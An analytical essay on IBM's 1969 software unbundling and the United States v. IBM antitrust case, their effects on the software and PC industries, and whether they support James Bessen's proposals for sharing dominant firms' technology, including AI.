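# IBM's 1969 Software Unbundling and United States v. IBM as Precedents for AI Antitrust

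## What did IBM change in 1969, and why?

In June 1969 International Business Machines (IBM), then the world's largest computer manufacturer, began charging separately for much of the software, engineering help and training it had included in the price of its computers. Selling several products or services together at one price is called bundling, so historians call this change unbundling. Five months earlier, the US government had sued IBM for monopolizing the computer market, in a case it dropped in 1982. Some scholars and officials credit the legal pressure with opening software to independent firms, and cite the episode as a reason to act against dominant technology companies, now including AI companies. Others think IBM would have unbundled anyway. Which view is right depends first on what IBM changed, which was less than the word "unbundling" suggests, and on why IBM changed it.

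### One price for everything

IBM's business was the mainframe, a large central computer serving a whole organisation. In the 1960s, its cheapest computers cost over $100,000 and the larger ones cost millions, according to the law professor Tim Wu in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020). Most customers leased their machines. Press reports in 1967 put IBM's market share at about 70 percent and that of Honeywell, the next largest maker, at 7.4 percent, according to the law professor Randal Picker in *The Arc of Monopoly* (2019).

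Much of that position rested on System/360, which IBM announced in April 1964. IBM's earlier computers were incompatible with one another. IBM (1964) offered the new line in a full range of sizes and speeds, with one standard interface for the devices around the processor, such as disk drives and printers. A customer could move to a larger model and keep the rest of the installation. As a result, a program written for one customer's machine could be useful to many others, and outside firms could build devices that plugged into IBM's computers.

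Before unbundling, IBM maintained customers' computers, trained their staff, sent "systems engineers" to help plan and design applications, and opened its library of programs to them, all without a separate charge. Burton Grad, who worked on software in IBM's sales arm, the Data Processing Division, described this bundle in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007). The practice dated from punched-card machines, when IBM employees would wire the plug boards for customers who needed it. The other manufacturers sold the same way.

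The library had four classes of programs. IBM's product divisions wrote the operating systems, programming languages and utilities, and its Data Processing Division wrote applications. Field engineers added programs they had written for particular customers. Customers also contributed their own programs, which IBM did not promise would work. A handful of outside companies nevertheless sold programs. One was Applied Data Research, where Martin Goetz, a founder and salesman, was trying to sell a product called Autoflow to people who were used to getting software free.

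### The law IBM had to worry about

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power through exclusionary conduct. A firm that wins its market by making better machines does not violate it. Bundling can be exclusionary, especially when it amounts to tying, where the buyer cannot get one product without the other. Courts in the 1960s treated tying by a firm with market power as almost automatically illegal.

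IBM knew this from experience. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against it for requiring its tabulating machine customers to buy their punched cards from IBM. The government sued again in 1952, when IBM held about 90 percent of the tabulating market, and the two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order on agreed terms without a finding of guilt. According to *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, by the economist Richard Langlois, IBM agreed to sell its machines as well as lease them, on comparable terms, to license its present and future patents at reasonable rates, and to help competitors enter the card business until IBM made less than half of all punched cards. Watson, the new chief executive, did not mind much, because he thought the future lay in electronics, which the decree left IBM free to pursue.

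### From the inquiry to the announcement

The Justice Department opened a new investigation of IBM in January 1967. That year, Arch McGill, an IBM marketing executive, sponsored a proposal to sell software, based on a study Grad had worked on. Management rejected it because charging for programs might drive away hardware customers. McGill returned with a deeper study in 1968, and management refused again.

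IBM then reversed itself within months. According to Grad, chief executive Thomas Watson Jr. had concluded by about November 1968 that the bundle would not survive a legal challenge. On 6 December IBM announced that it intended to change its software practices, and Watson set up a task force of more than a hundred people to work out how. That month, Control Data, which competed with IBM in very fast computers, and the Data Processing Financial and General Corporation, a customer, each filed a private antitrust suit against IBM.

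The government filed its own complaint on 17 January 1969, the last full business day of the Johnson administration. *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* (Edwin Dale, 1969) reported the charges in the New York Times the same day. The first charge was that IBM used its single price to favour some customers with extra software and support, and to limit the growth of an independent software industry. The complaint also accused IBM of pricing computers for unusually low profit where rivals were strong, and of announcing machines it knew it was unlikely to finish on time. The government asked for relief that could include a breakup. IBM called the action unwarranted and pointed to more than sixty competing manufacturers.

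Picker finds the theory of harm from bundling less than clear and distinguishes two versions, both of which the government may have meant. In the first, bundling harmed software firms, which had to compete with a free product. In the second, it harmed rival computer makers, because without an independent software industry to rely on, a company that was good at hardware also had to supply programs and services.

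Goetz recalled in a Computer History Museum interview (2013) that his company sued IBM in April to protect its plans for new products. IBM announced the unbundling on 23 June.

### What IBM unbundled, and what it did not

IBM offered seventeen programs, which it called program products, for separate lease. It also put prices on systems engineering, education and custom programming, and it cut hardware prices by 3 percent to reflect what they no longer included. These were changes in pricing, and IBM did not publish technical secrets or license its technology to competitors.

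Grad thought only a few of the seventeen had real success. The most successful were IMS, which managed databases, and CICS, which let many users at terminals run transactions at once. Nobody foresaw how well they would do. The task force believed it could sell more than a hundred copies of each, but the marketing staff laughed and would support a forecast of only about forty for CICS. CICS eventually sold some 15,000 copies. Because the pricing method depended on the forecast, IBM priced both products low.

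Customers could lease the programs but not own them. The research centre CREATe traces this to the task force's view that copyright protection was usable but weak. Selling a copy would have weakened it further by exhausting some of IBM's rights in that copy, so IBM wrote a licence agreement instead.

The 3 percent cut caused an uproar, and to many customers unbundling looked like a price increase. The trade press had guessed that software and services accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the price, according to the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985), and one commentator noted that IBM had raised prices by 3 percent only months before.

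The task force's hardest argument was over operating systems, the software that controls the machine and runs the other programs. The product divisions that wrote them insisted on keeping them free. Hugh Williams represented those divisions on the three-person software team, alongside Grad and the team's head, Ted Climis. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams explains that they agreed to classify software essential to running the hardware as "system control programming" and keep it in the hardware price. IBM could charge for everything on the other side of "the line", as people at the company called it.

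The rule worked well enough for clear cases. The operating system stayed bundled, as did the assembler, a basic programming language that IBM needed to maintain the rest. RPG, a language for producing business reports, was practically the standard language of IBM's small machines, but someone argued unsuccessfully that this made it essential on them. Database software could have gone either way. In doubtful cases the team often went by which division had written the program, an administrative test rather than a technical one. IBM's lawyers tried analogies with cars and tyres, or cars and petrol. Williams thought neither fitted, and remarked that the petrol comparison, the closer of the two, would have meant charging for the operating system.

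Grad said more bluntly that the line had no underlying theory and that people at IBM expected a strong lawsuit to break it. No lawsuit did, and IBM did not price the last of its operating systems separately until the late 1970s. Williams said IBM kept them bundled because it thought a free market in operating systems would be disastrous for hardware sales.

### Why a price on IBM's own program helped its rivals

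An invented example shows what separate pricing changed. A company rents an IBM computer for $10,000 a month and needs a payroll program. IBM's program is worth $300 a month to the company. A small software firm offers a better one, worth $400 a month, for $200 a month. After unbundling, IBM cuts the rent by 3 percent and charges $250 a month for its program.

| Invented figures, per month | Before | After |
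|---|---|---|
| Hardware rent | $10,000 | $9,700 |
| Charge for IBM's program | $0 | $250 |
| Charge for the rival's program | $200 | $200 |
| Total bill with IBM's program | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| Total bill with the rival's program | $10,200 | $9,900 |

Before unbundling, the company chooses IBM's program because the rival's is worth $100 more to it but costs $200 more. After unbundling, the rival's program is still better and is now $50 cheaper than IBM's, so the company switches even though the rival has changed nothing.

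The rent doesn't affect which program the customer picks, because the customer pays it either way. A 15 percent cut in rent would have pleased the customer without changing that choice. IBM's price for its program does matter, because the rival can charge at most that price plus the value of the difference in quality. That limit is $100 when IBM's program is free and $350 when it costs $250. If IBM had charged only $50, the limit would have been $150 and the rival would still have lost.

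Competitors gained an opening because IBM ended the zero price, and the size of that opening depended on what IBM charged instead. The small hardware price cut could therefore have hurt them. Picker observes that software and service prices in proportion to a 3 percent reduction would not have left much room for entry. But IBM had told the task force that every priced program must make a profit, with no loss leaders, which Williams called a legal constraint. This rule stopped IBM from gradually returning to zero prices, one program at a time. The price of operating systems was still zero, so a potential competitor in that market faced the same problem in July 1969 as in May.

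### Fear of the law, or good business?

Most of those involved gave a legal reason. In his 1990 memoir, Watson recalls that Burke Marshall, IBM's general counsel and a former senior Justice Department official, regarded bundling as a glaring violation and warned that IBM would lose if it had to defend it. According to Grad, customers received very different amounts of help for the same money, so those who got little could sue for the help they had paid for, and competitors could sue over the tie. A monopolization verdict would let injured parties claim triple damages. Grad adds that if IBM separated its prices voluntarily, it might limit future claims and persuade the government not to file suit.

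Grad learned this from reading and was not present himself, so his account is weaker as independent support for Watson. The 1985 interviews are better evidence because they predate the memoir by five years. In them, Williams said that the main aim was to avoid a Justice Department suit, that there was "no positive motivation", and that IBM would have delayed the change another five years if it could. McGill said flatly that it was a legal decision. His statement carries some weight because he had campaigned for priced software and could easily have remembered June 1969 as a belated victory for the business case.

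The main dissent came from Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke, whose 1983 history of the industry stressed the rising cost of customer support. Fisher had been IBM's economic witness against the government, and IBM had good reason during the case to deny that it had changed its prices out of guilt or fear; Grad remembered the government treating the unbundling as an admission. Still, the cost pressure was real, because hardware kept getting cheaper to make while programming took more and more skilled labour. McGill described groups so short of budget that they borrowed staff from branch offices and hid them around the company. But McGill's remedy was to charge for software, which management had rejected twice. Rising costs therefore explain why the idea was available in 1968, but not why management changed its answer that autumn.

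Langlois argues more broadly that unbundling was "already in the works" and would have happened without the antitrust threat. System/360 was a platform on which others could write programs, so it made little sense for IBM to keep supplying them all. It had also attracted makers of plug-compatible equipment. IBM's trial history, *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 2* (1980), dates the first plug-compatible disk drives, made by Memorex, to 1968. IBM recovered its software costs through its hardware prices, so a customer who bought Memorex drives kept using IBM's software while paying IBM less towards it, a problem that a separate charge for software would fix.

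Charging separately for software would have helped IBM against makers of plug-compatible drives, but IBM kept giving away the operating system, the software those drives most depended on, without even a copyright. Grad thought this mix of priced and free software created opportunities for leasing companies and later for makers of cloned computers, and that IBM should have priced operating systems immediately. If plug-compatible competition had driven the 1968 decision, IBM's choice of what to charge for would be very hard to explain. The choice makes much more sense if IBM was giving up what its lawyers said it must and using the rest to protect hardware sales.

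Langlois also points to the barriers to selling software separately. The historian Martin Campbell-Kelly explains in *Not All Bad* (2005) that companies could not generally patent software in the 1960s and that copyright gave little practical protection against copying, so IBM had good reason to hesitate. This seems right, but it explains IBM's delay more than its motive for unbundling. It still leaves the threat of a suit as what forced IBM to solve the problem in a six-month rush.

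Langlois relies most on the testimony of Watts Humphrey, who ran programming development at IBM. He quotes Humphrey's *Software unbundling* (2002), which says that management acted "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit", with the 1956 decree as the first trigger. InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* describes the legal motive more vividly. While a corporate committee was studying how to price programs, the lawyers warned that a monopolist's bundle was illegal in itself. Picker doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the business reasons from the strategic ones, because the whole decision took place under investigation. That caution is fair for the idea of charging for software, but the two refusals followed by a sudden yes suggest that the lawyers' advice explains the timing.

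### Would it have happened anyway?

IBM would quite possibly have unbundled its software without the antitrust threat, which is consistent with the claim that the threat hastened the change. Langlois grants that antitrust may have moved the process along. Wu grants that unbundling might have happened anyway and argues only that the pressure sped it up. They disagree about how long the delay would otherwise have been and how much it would have mattered.

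Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) briefly argues that IBM would probably have unbundled without a case, because computer companies bundle and unbundle all the time. That may be right, but it does not show when IBM would have done so. The only figure from a participant is Williams's five years, which was an offhand remark, and he added that he could not speak for the corporation.

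Operating systems offer a rough test of what IBM would have done without antitrust pressure. No court ordered IBM to charge for them, but it began doing so about a decade after 1969, once managers had seen that software could be a business in its own right. This supports Langlois on where IBM was heading and Williams on how slowly it would have got there. The test is imperfect because IBM learned that software could make money partly from the programs it had been pushed into pricing, and because the government's suit was pending throughout.

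IBM announced its decision to unbundle six weeks before the government filed its complaint, so the suit itself cannot have caused the decision. To the extent that the law was a cause, IBM was responding to the expectation of a suit, which unbundling failed to prevent.

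## What did the unbundling and the lawsuit do to the computer industry?

The government continued its suit against IBM until 1982 despite the unbundling. For most of the 1970s, the computer industry was therefore affected by both IBM's new prices and the chance that a court would break IBM up. Separate pricing almost certainly helped independent software firms, although some were already in business and the market stayed small for years. The evidence that the lawsuit kept IBM from taking over the personal computer market is much weaker.

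### Thirteen years in court

Besides the single price, the government objected to IBM's low-profit "fighting machines", to its premature announcements, which gave customers a reason to wait instead of buying from someone else, and to its special discounts for universities, which the government saw as an attempt to dominate the education market. The government wanted to break up IBM.

Little happened in the government's case for the first three years. Burton Grad recalled in the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002) that the government seemed to be depending on Control Data, which had assembled a huge database of IBM's alleged misdeeds for its own suit. Control Data settled in January 1973 and agreed to hand the database over to IBM. According to Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, IBM destroyed it at once, which set back the government's preparations.

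The trial opened in May 1975, and the two sides finished presenting their evidence in June 1981. The judge, David Edelstein, put almost no limit on testimony. One government witness testified for more than six months, and on some days lawyers read depositions into the record. According to Wu, the government's case filled 104,000 pages of transcript and IBM's had 856 witnesses, most of whom are unlikely to have appeared in person. According to Truth on the Market, more than half of the practices at issue when the trial began involved products that had not existed in 1969. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, the Reagan administration's antitrust chief, dropped the case as "without merit". No court had ruled on whether IBM broke the law, and IBM had accepted no remedy.

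A case without a verdict can still change how a company behaves. Wu calls this the "policeman at the elbow" effect, in which a firm on trial avoids anything that might help the prosecution. He cites the journalist Paul Carroll, who wrote that lawyers decided what people at IBM could say in meetings, that nobody could discuss market share in meaningful terms, and that developers could not buy a competitor's machine to see what was in it. Watson also said the case influenced everything IBM did, but Langlois notes that Watson's examples were mostly about language, such as a ban on military metaphors.

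These stories are good evidence that lawyers had power inside IBM, but weaker evidence that competition improved, since a company that can't study its rivals' products may just make worse ones. The law professor Richard Epstein, quoted in Truth on the Market, thinks the suit did harm because a smaller market share helped IBM's defence, which gave IBM a reason to keep its prices high. By his figures, IBM's share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982. But the growth of smaller computers that IBM was bad at selling could also explain the fall, so it does not establish that IBM was deliberately competing less hard.

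### The private suits and the European case

To settle a separate dispute with Control Data, IBM sold it the Service Bureau Corporation, a subsidiary that processed other companies' data, for $16 million. In *Captured Innovation* (2025), an article on how dominant technology firms hold back their own inventions, Showalter and Edelson write that the price was roughly a quarter of the subsidiary's market value. They regard the sale as effectively a divestiture that removed an important source of IBM's influence. At the Computer History Museum workshop, however, Bernard Goldstein, who had competed with the subsidiary, called it "sort of a Siberia" for IBM managers and doubted that IBM considered it very important.

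Other plaintiffs mostly lost. Telex, which made devices that plugged into IBM computers, sued in January 1972 and won $259.5 million the next year, but an appeals court reversed the award in 1975. Memorex sued over disk drives in 1973. The jury reached no verdict, the judge then ruled for IBM, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 1980. Showalter and Edelson reasonably argue that the private cases still mattered as a group. Telex's judgment alone was worth over a quarter of IBM's 1969 profit, and it stood for more than a year.

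The private suits did less for software. Applied Data Research, Martin Goetz's company, sued IBM in April 1969 over its plan to include a new time-sharing program with its operating system. The company settled about a year later. Goetz recalled that IBM tied the program to the operating system anyway, and that his company decided not to fight it again.

IBM still bundled some software after 1969, so Wu's argument that the pending government suit stopped it from bundling again is too strong. In 1978, in the middle of the trial, IBM made CICS, its transaction-processing program, the control mechanism for a database system on its smaller machines. Lee Keet sold a competing product, Task/Master, which had more than a fifth of the market. He told the Computer History Museum workshop that IBM's representatives had agreed this was a tie and said he could sue. He chose not to, and lost his new sales.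 In the early 1980s IBM combined fourteen products, including an operating system, into one package for small customers. After software firms complained, it let customers leave out products they did not want and pay less.

Unbundling also left outside firms short of technical information. A program that works with IBM's operating system depends on that system's interfaces, the rules by which one piece of software or hardware communicates with another. In 1973 ADAPSO, the trade association of software and computer services firms, asked IBM to give software companies these specifications as soon as it gave them to its own hardware organisation. It was still making nearly the same demands in 1987. Grad, who had represented IBM on the association's committee, thought the complaints influenced IBM's internal rules. Keet remembered IBM considering a rule on interfaces but never saw one issued.

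The European Commission obtained two commitments from IBM that the US government had not. In August 1984, IBM promised to give competitors timely interface information for its System/370 mainframes, the successors to System/360, so that they could attach their own products. Separate prices could not have given competitors that information. IBM also agreed to offer those computers in Europe without bundled main memory, and the Commission suspended its case.

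### The software industry before and after 1969

Showalter and Edelson say that, to their knowledge, the United States had no independent software companies when IBM announced its plans in late 1968, and more than 6,000 by 1980. They also put the industry's initial sales at zero. These starting figures are wrong, and they mention in the same article that Applied Data Research received a software patent in 1968.

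Firms had been writing programs to order since the 1950s. Lawrence Schoenberg, who founded the software firm AGS Computers, described the early ones in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence J. Schoenberg* (1985). Computer Usage Company started in 1956 and Computer Sciences Corporation in 1959. Computer Sciences' first contract was for a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. By 1969, Computer Sciences had revenue of $48 million, and Computer Applications, another of these firms, had $42 million.

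Software products, which a company writes once and sells many times, were rarer. Autoflow, which drew flowcharts of other programs, began as a $25,000 job for the computer maker RCA. Schoenberg remembered that Applied Data Research gave up the contract to keep the right to sell the program to others, which struck him as very sophisticated for the time. The company released Autoflow in 1965 and spent the next four years competing with IBM's free software. Informatics began selling Mark IV, a file management system, in 1967. Unbundling therefore made it easier to sell software products, but companies were already selling them.

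Packaged software also did not become a large business quickly. Sales passed $2.7 billion in 1980, according to Showalter and Edelson. In 1987 they came to $5.9 billion, according to figures that Wu quotes, compared with $14.2 billion for programming services and $7.1 billion for the design of integrated computer systems. If the two packaged software figures are comparable, sales grew by about 12 percent a year. Eighteen years after unbundling, packaged software still made up only about a fifth of the three categories combined. Its sales were also lower than IBM's revenue at the start of the 1970s, which was about $7.2 billion a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

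IBM also benefited from unbundling. Grad, whom Wu quotes, judged that it made IBM the largest supplier of software and services in the 1970s and 1980s, but that IBM could never control that business as it controlled mainframes. Databases are an example. Veterans at the Computer History Museum workshop disagreed about the market share of IBM's database product, IMS. Grad put it at 20 percent at most in the 1970s, Keet at more than half, and Goetz at a majority that later fell to about 40 percent. Even on the higher estimates, several independent firms had room to grow. CICS gave IBM more control, because companies writing programs for use at terminals came to build them around it.

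### How much of this was unbundling?

In the Computer History Museum interview, Grad said he believed that unbundling had created the software products business, but Schoenberg thought this was largely hindsight. He said many of the early companies dated from 1967 and 1968, when it was easy to raise money on the stock market. That market closed between June and August 1969, just as IBM announced its new prices, so few founders could have been counting on them. He accepted that unbundling created an opportunity and changed people's minds about whether software was worth paying for.

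Neither man had a list of companies that could settle the matter. Schoenberg's dates seriously weaken the idea that unbundling led people to start software companies, but they weaken the idea that it kept those companies alive less. A firm that raised money in 1968 still needed customers in 1971, and by then IBM also charged for its new programs.

System/360 mattered at least as much, because its compatible machines let a firm offer one program to thousands of customers. Some of IBM's old adversaries acknowledged this at the Computer History Museum workshop. Keet said that the industry would have been less successful without a dominant IBM, and the moderator, Oscar Schachter, asked the others to imagine ten computer makers with a tenth of the market each. Software firms gained from the end of IBM's free programs, but they also gained from IBM's dominance, because so many customers had bought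 its machines that they became a common standard.

Showalter and Edelson argue that IBM had to divide its software into modules to sell them separately, and that these modules needed consistent, well-documented interfaces that outsiders could use too. This is probably partly true. But IBM had announced System/360 with standard hardware interfaces five years before it unbundled, and ADAPSO would not have spent the fourteen years after unbundling asking for software interfaces if IBM had documented them as well as Showalter and Edelson suggest.

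The link to unbundling is even weaker for smaller computers. Showalter and Edelson list Oracle, founded in 1977, among the companies that grew out of the new market. Oracle built its database on an idea that an IBM researcher had published, but it sold its first version for minicomputers made by Digital Equipment, whose customers had never received IBM's free software. Grad saw an indirect influence on personal computers, because mainframe software had established the practice of charging for programs separately. He may be right, but most early makers of personal computers were too small to write a full range of programs and give them away, so independent firms would probably have sold software for those machines anyway.

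Unbundling had its clearest effect on mainframe software in the 1970s, where independent firms had competed mainly against free programs from IBM. Nobody has measured how much smaller that market would have been without unbundling.

### Did the lawsuit cost IBM the personal computer?

Wu's larger claim is that what the management scholar Joseph Porac called IBM's "antitrust phobia" partly explains two of its decisions about Microsoft. IBM assembled its PC mostly from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor and an operating system from Microsoft, then a firm of 32 people. While the lawsuit was still pending, IBM accepted a licence that left Microsoft free to supply other manufacturers, and companies such as Compaq were soon selling compatible computers, or clones. After the case was dismissed, IBM turned down Bill Gates's offer of a tenth of Microsoft.

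| Date | Event | State of the government's suit |
|---|---|---|
| July 1980 | IBM first calls Microsoft | Trial in its sixth year |
| August 1981 | IBM launches the PC | Both sides have finished their evidence |
| January 1982 | Baxter drops the case | Over |
| Late 1982 | IBM buys 12 percent of Intel | Over for less than a year |
| January 1985 | IBM ends the PC division's independence | Over for three years |
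| 1986 | IBM declines 10 percent of Microsoft | Over for four years |

Going by the dates, the lawsuit could have influenced the licence. IBM called Microsoft four months before the election of Ronald Reagan, whose appointee would drop the case. Langlois objects that the PC appeared just as IBM was "savoring victory" over the government, but that doesn't fit the timing of the negotiations.

Wu asks why a company as powerful as IBM would agree to a non-exclusive licence when an exclusive one would have taken no longer to sign. Porac thought that IBM wanted to avoid any future claim that it was dominating the personal computer market. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris similarly wrote in a 1993 book that IBM was wary of owning an operating system because software writers might sue. But by Wu's own account, IBM also offered to buy CP/M, the leading operating system for small computers, outright,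 which a company afraid of owning an operating system would hardly have done.

IBM's acceptance of a non-exclusive licence also has a more ordinary commercial explanation. In a 1994 interview quoted by Truth on the Market, Gates said that Microsoft's key demand was the right to license other manufacturers, and that it accepted a low fixed fee in return. Gates had reason to make this sound far-sighted, but the bargain was reasonable for IBM too. IBM owned the BIOS, the built-in code that connects the operating system to the hardware, and expected to use copyright to stop anyone from copying the PC. Without clones, an exclusive licence would have been worth little. The plan failed because engineers at Compaq and elsewhere wrote their own version without looking at IBM's code. Antitrust caution may have made IBM easier to bargain with, but its commercial reasons are enough to explain the licence.

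IBM also had an ordinary business reason to give the PC an open design. It wanted a product within a year and could not build one that fast by itself. Wu accepts most of this explanation, and adds that IBM had set up independent business units partly in case of a breakup, and that the PC came from one of them. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) traces the unit's independence to the commercial failure of the 4300, IBM's answer to the minicomputer. The 4300 had been a compromise between what customers wanted and what the mainframe division insisted on, and its failure led managers to conclude that a new kind of computer needed protection from the rest of the company.

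The loss of that protection is central to these three economists' explanation of IBM's decline in personal computers. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But it took risks that IBM's other divisions disliked. When its home computer, the PCjr, failed publicly, the mainframe division worried about IBM's reputation for reliability. When shops such as Sears sold PCs, IBM's own sales force lost commissions. Senior managers settled these conflicts by bringing the PC division back under central control. Its products then needed approval from the rest of the company and came out later than competitors' machines. Compaq, for example, sold the first PC with Intel's 386 processor. In 1987 IBM introduced the PS/2, whose new proprietary design would help PCs work with mainframes. Few PC buyers wanted that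 yet, and the clone makers agreed on their own standard.

This is a convincing account of how IBM lost control of PC hardware, and antitrust has no part in it. Langlois tells a similar story but goes too far in concluding that IBM's failure was "entirely" the result of its own structure, strategy and capabilities. The clone makers needed an operating system to exploit IBM's mistakes, and they had one because of the terms IBM accepted in 1980, while it was still on trial.

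Wu has also claimed, in a Vox interview quoted by Truth on the Market, that Apple would not exist without the IBM case, but the timing counts against this. Apple and its early competitors sold to hobbyists and gamers, and according to Bresnahan and colleagues, IBM's managers had no reason before 1979 to see those machines as an opportunity or a threat. Wu reports that IBM considered entering the small-computer market through an acquisition in the mid-1970s and that its lawyers discouraged it. But his example is Atari, and he says it is unclear whether antitrust concerns stopped IBM.

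IBM's refusal of the Microsoft stake is harder to attribute to the lawsuit, which had ended four years earlier. Wu argues that IBM feared a new one, citing Carroll's report that William Lowe, who ran the PC business, said IBM did not want to look too dominant in PCs. The fear had some basis, since the 1956 decree and the undertaking to the European Commission still bound the company. But Langlois points out that in late 1982 IBM had paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel, the other supplier on which the PC most depended. IBM did that to keep Intel afloat, and it may have become more cautious as its own PC sales grew. Even so, if the lawsuit had left IBM with a lasting fear of owning part of a key supplier, it would not have bought the Intel shares within a year of the case ending. The Microsoft stake, a tenth of the company's shares, also would not by itself have given IBM control of the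 operating system.

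## Does the IBM case support James Bessen's plan for spreading dominant firms' technology?

Tim Wu sees IBM's history as a reason to sue dominant technology firms. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, draws a different lesson from it. In *The New Goliaths* (2022), he argues that large firms across the economy hold back competition by keeping their best software to themselves, and that governments should get them to share it without breaking them up. He cites IBM's 1969 unbundling as one precedent. It supports the idea that legal pressure can hurry a company into changing how it sells its products, but it offers little evidence about sharing, because IBM shared almost nothing new. AT&T's patent licensing in 1956, another of his examples, is a better test, and it worked only in some markets.

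### Why the software stays where it is

Mass production kept costs down by making everything the same. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (2021), a report drawn from the book, Bessen argues that custom-built software has removed much of this trade-off between cost and variety. Walmart's systems let it stock a huge range of goods cheaply and change the mix as demand changes. Big banks use customers' transaction data to tailor credit card offers to individual borrowers. Bessen thinks this is good for customers and for the firms' workers, who earn more than people in comparable jobs elsewhere.

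Bessen complains that dominant firms' technology no longer spreads to other firms. Economists call this spread diffusion. General Motors introduced the automatic transmission in 1940, and by the early 1950s all the major car manufacturers offered one. Some had licensed it from General Motors, while others had developed their own. Today's software systems are harder to copy because they are large and complex. Skilled workers also change jobs less often, so they carry less knowledge to other firms. And a company has little reason to license a system whose purpose is to set it apart from its rivals.

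Two firms may fail to agree on a licence even when it would benefit society. Suppose a retailer's system earns it an extra $500 million a year, and licensing it to a competitor would cut that to $300 million because the two would compete harder. The competitor would gain $120 million, and shoppers would gain $150 million from lower prices and better choice. The retailer needs a fee of at least $200 million, but the competitor will pay at most $120 million. They make no deal, although the two firms and their customers would together have been $70 million better off with one.

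Bessen argues that without dominant firms' technology, smaller firms with good ideas grow more slowly and rarely overtake the leaders. Productivity then suffers across the economy, because the best new firms do not get big enough to raise the average.

### How good is the evidence?

US firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on software that they wrote for themselves or had custom-built, nearly as much as they invested in non-IT industrial equipment. Bessen puts the 1985 figure at $19 billion, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* in Becker's Hospital Review.

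*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this spending protects market leaders by counting how often one of an industry's four largest firms by sales had left the top four after four years. The chance of leaving fell from over 20 percent to around 10 percent, according to figures from Bessen quoted by the news site Enterprise. Over the same period, the gap between the leaders and the next tier of firms grew sharply in software spending but did not change in acquisitions, research spending or lobbying. Bessen and his colleagues conclude that software investments can explain most of the decline in displacement of leading firms, and that the relationship appears to be causal.

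The halving depends on the starting date. Turnover among the leaders had been rising until 2000, according to Kevin Michel's summary of the study, so the comparison starts near a peak. A critical review of *The New Goliaths* in the New York Journal of Books notes that in Bessen's own data, disruption in the last decade was about as common as in the 1970s. It also cites studies of narrowly defined industries that found almost no increase in concentration between 2002 and 2017. The drop was smaller in banking, where the rate fell by about a third, from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, according to *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen 2023). The evidence that software helps leaders stay on top is fairly good, but it doesn't establish that today's leaders are unusually safe by historical standards.

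Bessen's later research suggests another reason why rivals fall behind. In *The Intangible Divide*, Bessen and Wang (2024) used US Census data to show that a few hundred firms accounted for more than 90 percent of the growth in capital spending on software and research. Companies invested less when their rivals invested more. From 2013 to 2018, Walmart advertised online for 4,131 software developers and Dollar General for 18. Bessen and Wang think Dollar General invests less because any new product line would probably face competition from Walmart. If so, access to Walmart's software would lower Dollar General's costs but would not remove the main deterrent to its expansion.

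*The Intangible Gap*, a 2026 paper by Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang, finds instead that smaller US firms invest disproportionately in intangible capital, which includes software and research. This is partly compatible with Bessen and Wang's result, since small firms can spend a lot for their size while a few very large firms account for most of the spending. But Bessen and Wang also find that most firms make no detectable capital investment in software or research in a given year, which is harder to reconcile with the finding about smaller firms.

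Bessen counts AI as one component of the systems he describes, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists papers on AI start-ups' use of data and on barriers to adopting AI. The most direct recent test of whether AI has the effect he fears is *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), which used job advertisements asking for AI skills to estimate which industries were adopting it. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in an industry whose AI hiring grew one standard deviation more than average. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

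Their explanation is that AI helps large firms first, because adopting it has a fixed cost, and then helps smaller ones as it gets cheaper. In their model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report a Census Bureau survey that put the share at 18 percent around the end of 2025. The test covers fewer than ninety industries, and job advertisements are a rough measure of AI use. Still, it suggests that a technology that firms can buy may spread without any order to share it, though it doesn't address Bessen's concern about systems that nobody sells.

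### Opening up instead of breaking up

Bessen opposes breakups because he thinks only large firms can build these systems and that splitting the firms might destroy what customers like about them. He told BU Today's *School of Law Expert*, in an interview published when the book came out, that governments should "encourage or compel" these firms to make parts of their systems and data available, especially to innovative smaller companies.

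Bessen's most concrete proposal is open banking, in which a bank must let customers share their transaction data with another company through a standard software interface. The European Union has required this since 2018. He would also give regulators access to the code inside products, after Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests. He would restrict agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and use compulsory licensing of patents more often in antitrust cases. In SCL's *Book Review* (2023), the competition researcher Ben Evans, who otherwise admires the book, calls its unbundling remedies "rather too general". That seems fair, since much depends on which parts a firm must share and what it may charge.

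Bessen's favourite model is Amazon Web Services. In the early 2000s Amazon built computing infrastructure that could handle the large and uneven traffic of its online shop. In 2006 it began renting that infrastructure to the public, which started the cloud computing industry and made Amazon a lot of money. Bessen calls this unbundling and groups it with the actions of IBM in 1969 and Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in 1956.

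| Case | What outsiders could get before | What changed | Why the firm did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1956 | Patent licences, at 1 to 6 percent of net sales | Existing patents became free to most firms | To settle a suit that sought a breakup |
| IBM, 1969 | IBM's programs, at no separate charge | IBM put a price on seventeen programs | Mainly fear of an antitrust suit |
| Amazon, 2006 | No access to Amazon's infrastructure | Anyone could rent it | Its own commercial choice |

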